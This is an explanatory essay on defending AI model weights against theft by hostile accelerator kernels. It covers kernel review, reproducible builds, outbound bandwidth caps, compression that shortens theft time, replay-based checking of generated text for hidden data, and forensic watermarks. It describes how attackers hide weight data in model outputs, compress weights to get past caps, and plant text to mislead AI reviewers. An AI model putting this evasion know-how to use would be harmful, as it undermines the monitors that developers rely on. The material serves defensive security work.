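Reviewers normally read source code, but the accelerator runs machine code, so a hostile engineer could submit harmless source code with machine code built from a different source. To prevent this, Hugging Face's *Security*, a guide for people who publish kernels on the company's platform, tells them never to accept a contribution that includes compiled files, and to build the kernel themselves after reviewing the source. It also tells them to check every changed line, even from a trusted colleague, as if someone had stolen that colleague's credentials.

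If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same machine code, bit for bit, a second team can check the result by compiling the source on its own machines and comparing. A difference means that something other than the source affected one of the builds. Hugging Face asks publishers to build only from a recorded version of the source and inside a sandbox, which keeps stray files on the build machine from affecting the result. Full reproducibility is still a goal for its build tool.

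Matching builds don't rule out a hostile compiler, since it would give both teams the same bad code. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted code base, unless a tool such as Honeycomb or Volta examines its output.

With these measures in place, a valid signature shows that the key holder approved these exact bytes, and a reproducible build shows which source they came from. Neither prevents composition attacks or shows that the kernel does only what it is supposed to do.

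The defender has to review a kernel before it runs, because there may be little to see afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that trusted execution environments disable debugging features such as breakpoints, traces and counters. This prevents both attackers and defenders from watching the computation.

### Can reviewers keep up?

PyTorch alone contains 27,987 kernels, according to the Guardian paper. At one working day per kernel, checking them all would take one reviewer about 127 years. This estimate is crude, since many of the kernels are probably variants of the same code. But the work would never be finished, because new accelerators, number formats and model designs require new kernels.

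AI systems make the problem worse. Language models already write working kernels, such as the three by Claude Code that Volta verified. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a developer close to automating its AI research, whose models would write and run experiments themselves. If a hundred AI agents each wrote one kernel a day, the developer would need a hundred reviewers at the same assumed pace. Testing can't replace the reviewers, since kernels can pass tests without doing the computation they are supposed to do. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that hostile code may contain text designed to mislead an AI reviewer, so a developer can't simply hand the job to a language model.

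One reason to review kernels in advance is that few of them need weights. The earlier table lists eight kinds that read weights, though some read only a short list of scales. If a developer needed each kind in three number formats for two generations of accelerators, the library would have 48 kernels. One reviewer could spend a week on each and finish in about a year. These numbers are illustrative, and supporting many shapes would raise the total, but it is still far below 27,987.

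Automated kernel writing need not overwhelm the reviewers either. Because the speed of a plain multiplication hardly depends on the values of X and W, an AI agent can try thousands of candidates outside the enclave, on random numbers in place of the real weights, and submit only the fastest. The developer reviews one kernel rather than thousands. (This works less well for compressed weights, where accuracy depends on the actual numbers, so the chosen kernel would need a further test inside the enclave.)

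The small library of approved kernels seems more realistic for serving a finished model, because the model's design stays fixed for months and a slightly slower, already approved kernel will usually do. Research on optimizers, compressed formats and training, however, involves changing the kernels that read weights, so a developer has to choose between slower research and weaker review. Reviewers can ease this tradeoff by rejecting complicated kernels and requiring the rest to add numbers in a fixed order, so that trusted code can check the output for an exact match.

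Even careful reviewers make mistakes, however, and an attacker with a billion dollars needs only one.

### A physical limit on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues would put hardware on the enclave's outgoing connection to cap how much data can leave per second. This would slow the theft of weights even if a hostile kernel passed review, copied weights into its output and had help from other code inside the enclave. The cap works even if nobody notices the leak, and regardless of which kernel, program or person caused it, provided that the data has no other way out.

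If the cap is 1 GB a day, a 1 TB model takes

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days.

One gigabyte a day is about 93,000 bits per second, less than an ordinary MP3 stream. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the attacker uses the whole connection for stolen weights.

The idea depends on models being much larger than the results that need to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. That condition is plausible for a laboratory that uses its best model internally. To stay under the cap, the laboratory can keep work that uses a lot of data inside the enclave and send out only summaries, remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or have the model send short experiment plans for weaker models outside to carry out.

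A popular chatbot would need a much higher cap. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an average user generates ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. A cap of 1 GB a day would therefore serve about 33,000 users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 TB a day, three times the size of the 1 TB model. Images, audio and video need far more. One remedy, which Brown and colleagues credit to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt, is to compress the outputs. They themselves suggest producing the media on separate machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights send out only text.

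Developers have begun to use such limits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, report that Anthropic limits outbound traffic to protect its weights, citing the company's announcement of stronger protections in May 2025. They don't give the size of the limit. (One of them, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic.)

### What the limit costs distributed training

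Large training runs may use several data centres. Commonly, each centre holds a copy of the model, computes gradients from its own data and exchanges them with the others. In ordinary training, this exchange happens at every step. A full set of gradients for a 1 TB model takes up about 1 TB in the same number format, so a single exchange would take about 1,000 days through a connection capped at 1 GB a day.

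Thiergart and colleagues go further and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may make distributed training infeasible. One speculative alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Each site would train alone for a day, and couriers would then deliver the gradients. If a training step took ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, so the sites' copies of the model could come to differ greatly.

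The draft leaves open whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be safe enough to relax this rule. It also gives no figure for the cap, which each organisation would set based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Shipping encrypted disks creates another weakness, because a thief who copies a disk in transit then needs to steal only the key. A 256-bit key can pass through a 1 GB-a-day connection in about 3 milliseconds. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to keep keys in dedicated hardware that the host can't read.

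### How compression shortens the wait

A thief can compress the weights before sending them out. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the 1 TB model would take 250 days to leak rather than 1,000. Brown and colleagues investigated how much further a thief could compress the weights. Developers compress weights so that the model still runs fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

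They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. After compressing it, they trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training. The table shows its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows the result of applying the same compression to the 1 TB model, assuming it starts at 16 bits per weight.

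| Bits per weight | MMLU score after repair | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5% | 1,000 days |
| 2.03 | 55.5% | 127 days |
| 1.15 | 54.9% | 72 days |
| 0.58 | 48.4% | 36 days |
| 0.1 | Not tested | 6 days |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. They suggest that 0.1 bits might be enough because they could reconstruct the weights of Llama 3 70B with little numerical error at that size, but they did not test whether the reconstructed model still worked.

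They also argue that larger models are easier to compress, but their tests of ability don't yet confirm this. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. It received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, which may explain the difference. A defender can reasonably plan for 14-fold compression and treat 160-fold as a warning.

A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is p per day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues assume a p of 0.1%. The attacker then has a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-day theft undetected, and a 93% chance if compression cuts it to 72 days. The real value of p is unknown and would probably rise if the attacker sent more data.

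The developer can counter compression by basing the cap on the compressed size of the weights. If an attacker can compress them 14-fold, the developer would have to lower the cap from 1 GB to about 72 MB a day for the theft to still take 1,000 days.

### Checking generated text by replaying it

A public service can't lower its traffic that far, so it needs to limit how much stolen data its traffic can hide. Rinberg and colleagues do this for generated text. They assume an attacker who fully controls the server running the model and sends pieces of the weights to an accomplice, hidden in ordinary-looking answers. A hostile kernel could act as this attacker if it could change which words the model produces.

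The defence relies on a model's choice of words being repeatable. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using random numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same weights, prompt and seed can therefore work out which token an honest server would have picked.

#### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define success and failure with a game:

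1. A random string of n bits stands in for the weights. A seed is also drawn at random.
2. The attacker's program on the server receives both and writes an answer of limited length.
3. A checking program, the warden, receives the seed and the answer. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise the accomplice reads the answer and tries to reconstruct the string. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

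A good warden rarely flags an honest answer and lets the attacker do almost no better than guessing. The accomplice also has the seed in the version most favourable to the attacker.

The limit on the leak comes from counting, as it does for a kernel's output. If the warden would accept Aₜ different tokens at position t, an answer can carry at most

log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + log₂ A₃ + …

bits. Take an answer of 500 tokens. If the attacker could choose every token freely, each would carry about 16 bits, for a total of 8,000. If the warden accepts only one token at 490 positions and either of two at the other 10, the answer can carry 10 bits.

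Rounding causes tiny differences in the computed probabilities, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so the warden must sometimes accept more than one token. This happened at about 2% of positions in the experiments. Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits for an accomplice without the seed, but they assume that such positions occur independently of one another. They note that an attacker might find prompts that produce more of these positions.

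#### Replay on a separate server

The gateway to the outside records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks a random sample and checks it with a trusted copy of the model. The server can process each prompt and its recorded answer together in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. This typically achieves 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating text.

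For each token, the verifier estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick it with that seed, allowing for rounding. It accepts tokens whose likelihood is above a threshold. It classes the rest as suspicious if the model ranked them among its most likely choices, and as dangerous otherwise.

The sample can be small, however many answers the service sends. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 random answers gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

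#### Results

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models, all open, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check worked slightly less well with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

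The paper gives inconsistent figures for the false-alarm rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly treats as dangerous. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The discussion of the results calls the rate only "minimal". If errors are independent, a rate of 1% would cause at least one false alarm in 99% of honest 500-token answers, while a rate of 0.01% would cause at least one in about 5% of them. Until someone settles the figure, a developer should measure the rate on its own traffic before blocking answers automatically.

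The 200-fold slowdown also assumes that the attacker could otherwise choose every token freely, but the result would be gibberish that a simple filter could catch. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker can hide about 5 bits per word in natural text. Compared with that attacker, the slowdown would be closer to 50-fold. Leaking the weights would take 200 days at full size, but only about two weeks with 14-fold compression.

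#### What a hostile kernel changes

The verification server must not run the custom kernel it is checking. If it did, the kernel could make the same changes to the text there, and the two answers would match. The server should run trusted reference kernels instead. These can be slower, because the server checks only a sample and nobody is waiting for its answers.

Reference kernels round differently from fast ones, so honest answers will differ more often and the warden has to accept more alternatives. Developers can reduce these differences by making their kernels deterministic. When Rinberg and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt with the same seed, OpenAI's hosted 4o-mini branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B running on their own machine under controlled conditions.

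The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot choose the seeds, alter the records or predict which answers the verifier will check. Every outgoing message must match a user's request. The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so it should send out only its verdicts. The guarantee does not cover timing or other side channels.

If the verifier checks its sample hours later, it can only report a theft in progress. Rinberg and colleagues mention a stricter option, which is to hold each answer until it passes and generate it again if it fails. This would stop any leak the verifier detects, but it would have to check every answer, and every user would have to wait.

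Most importantly for custom kernels, the method covers only generated text, not other research outputs such as logged activations. Generating text discards nearly all the detail in the model's numbers, because each step outputs only one token from a vocabulary of many thousands. A researcher who exports Y, however, receives the numbers themselves. The bandwidth cap does apply to these exports, but 1 GB a day allows only about 15 copies of Y. Researchers who study activations therefore have to work inside the enclave, where they can't program interactively, and take out only small summaries.

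### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One trains the model to make its weights harder to compress, but the 3–10% gain would extend a 72-day theft by about a week at most.

Another approach changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder. A kernel that leaks W over many calls would face the same obstacle, so the idea may be worth developing, but it is currently too weak to rely on.

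They consider a forensic watermark the most promising. Before installing a copy of the model, the developer makes small changes to selected weights to encode 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data centre. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the developer can read the mark and learn which copy leaked and when. This would narrow the search for a hostile kernel to those that ran there at that time. Computing the mark for one layer took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100.

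Brown and colleagues could still recover all 128 bits of the mark after further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, they tested only one layer and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. They also do not report whether it survives their own compression, which discards most of the detail in the weights and which they expect a thief to use.

A watermark doesn't prevent or slow a leak, and the developer can read it only with access to the stolen weights. The developer may get that access if a criminal sells or publishes the model, but an intelligence agency that runs the model on its own machines would never provide it.
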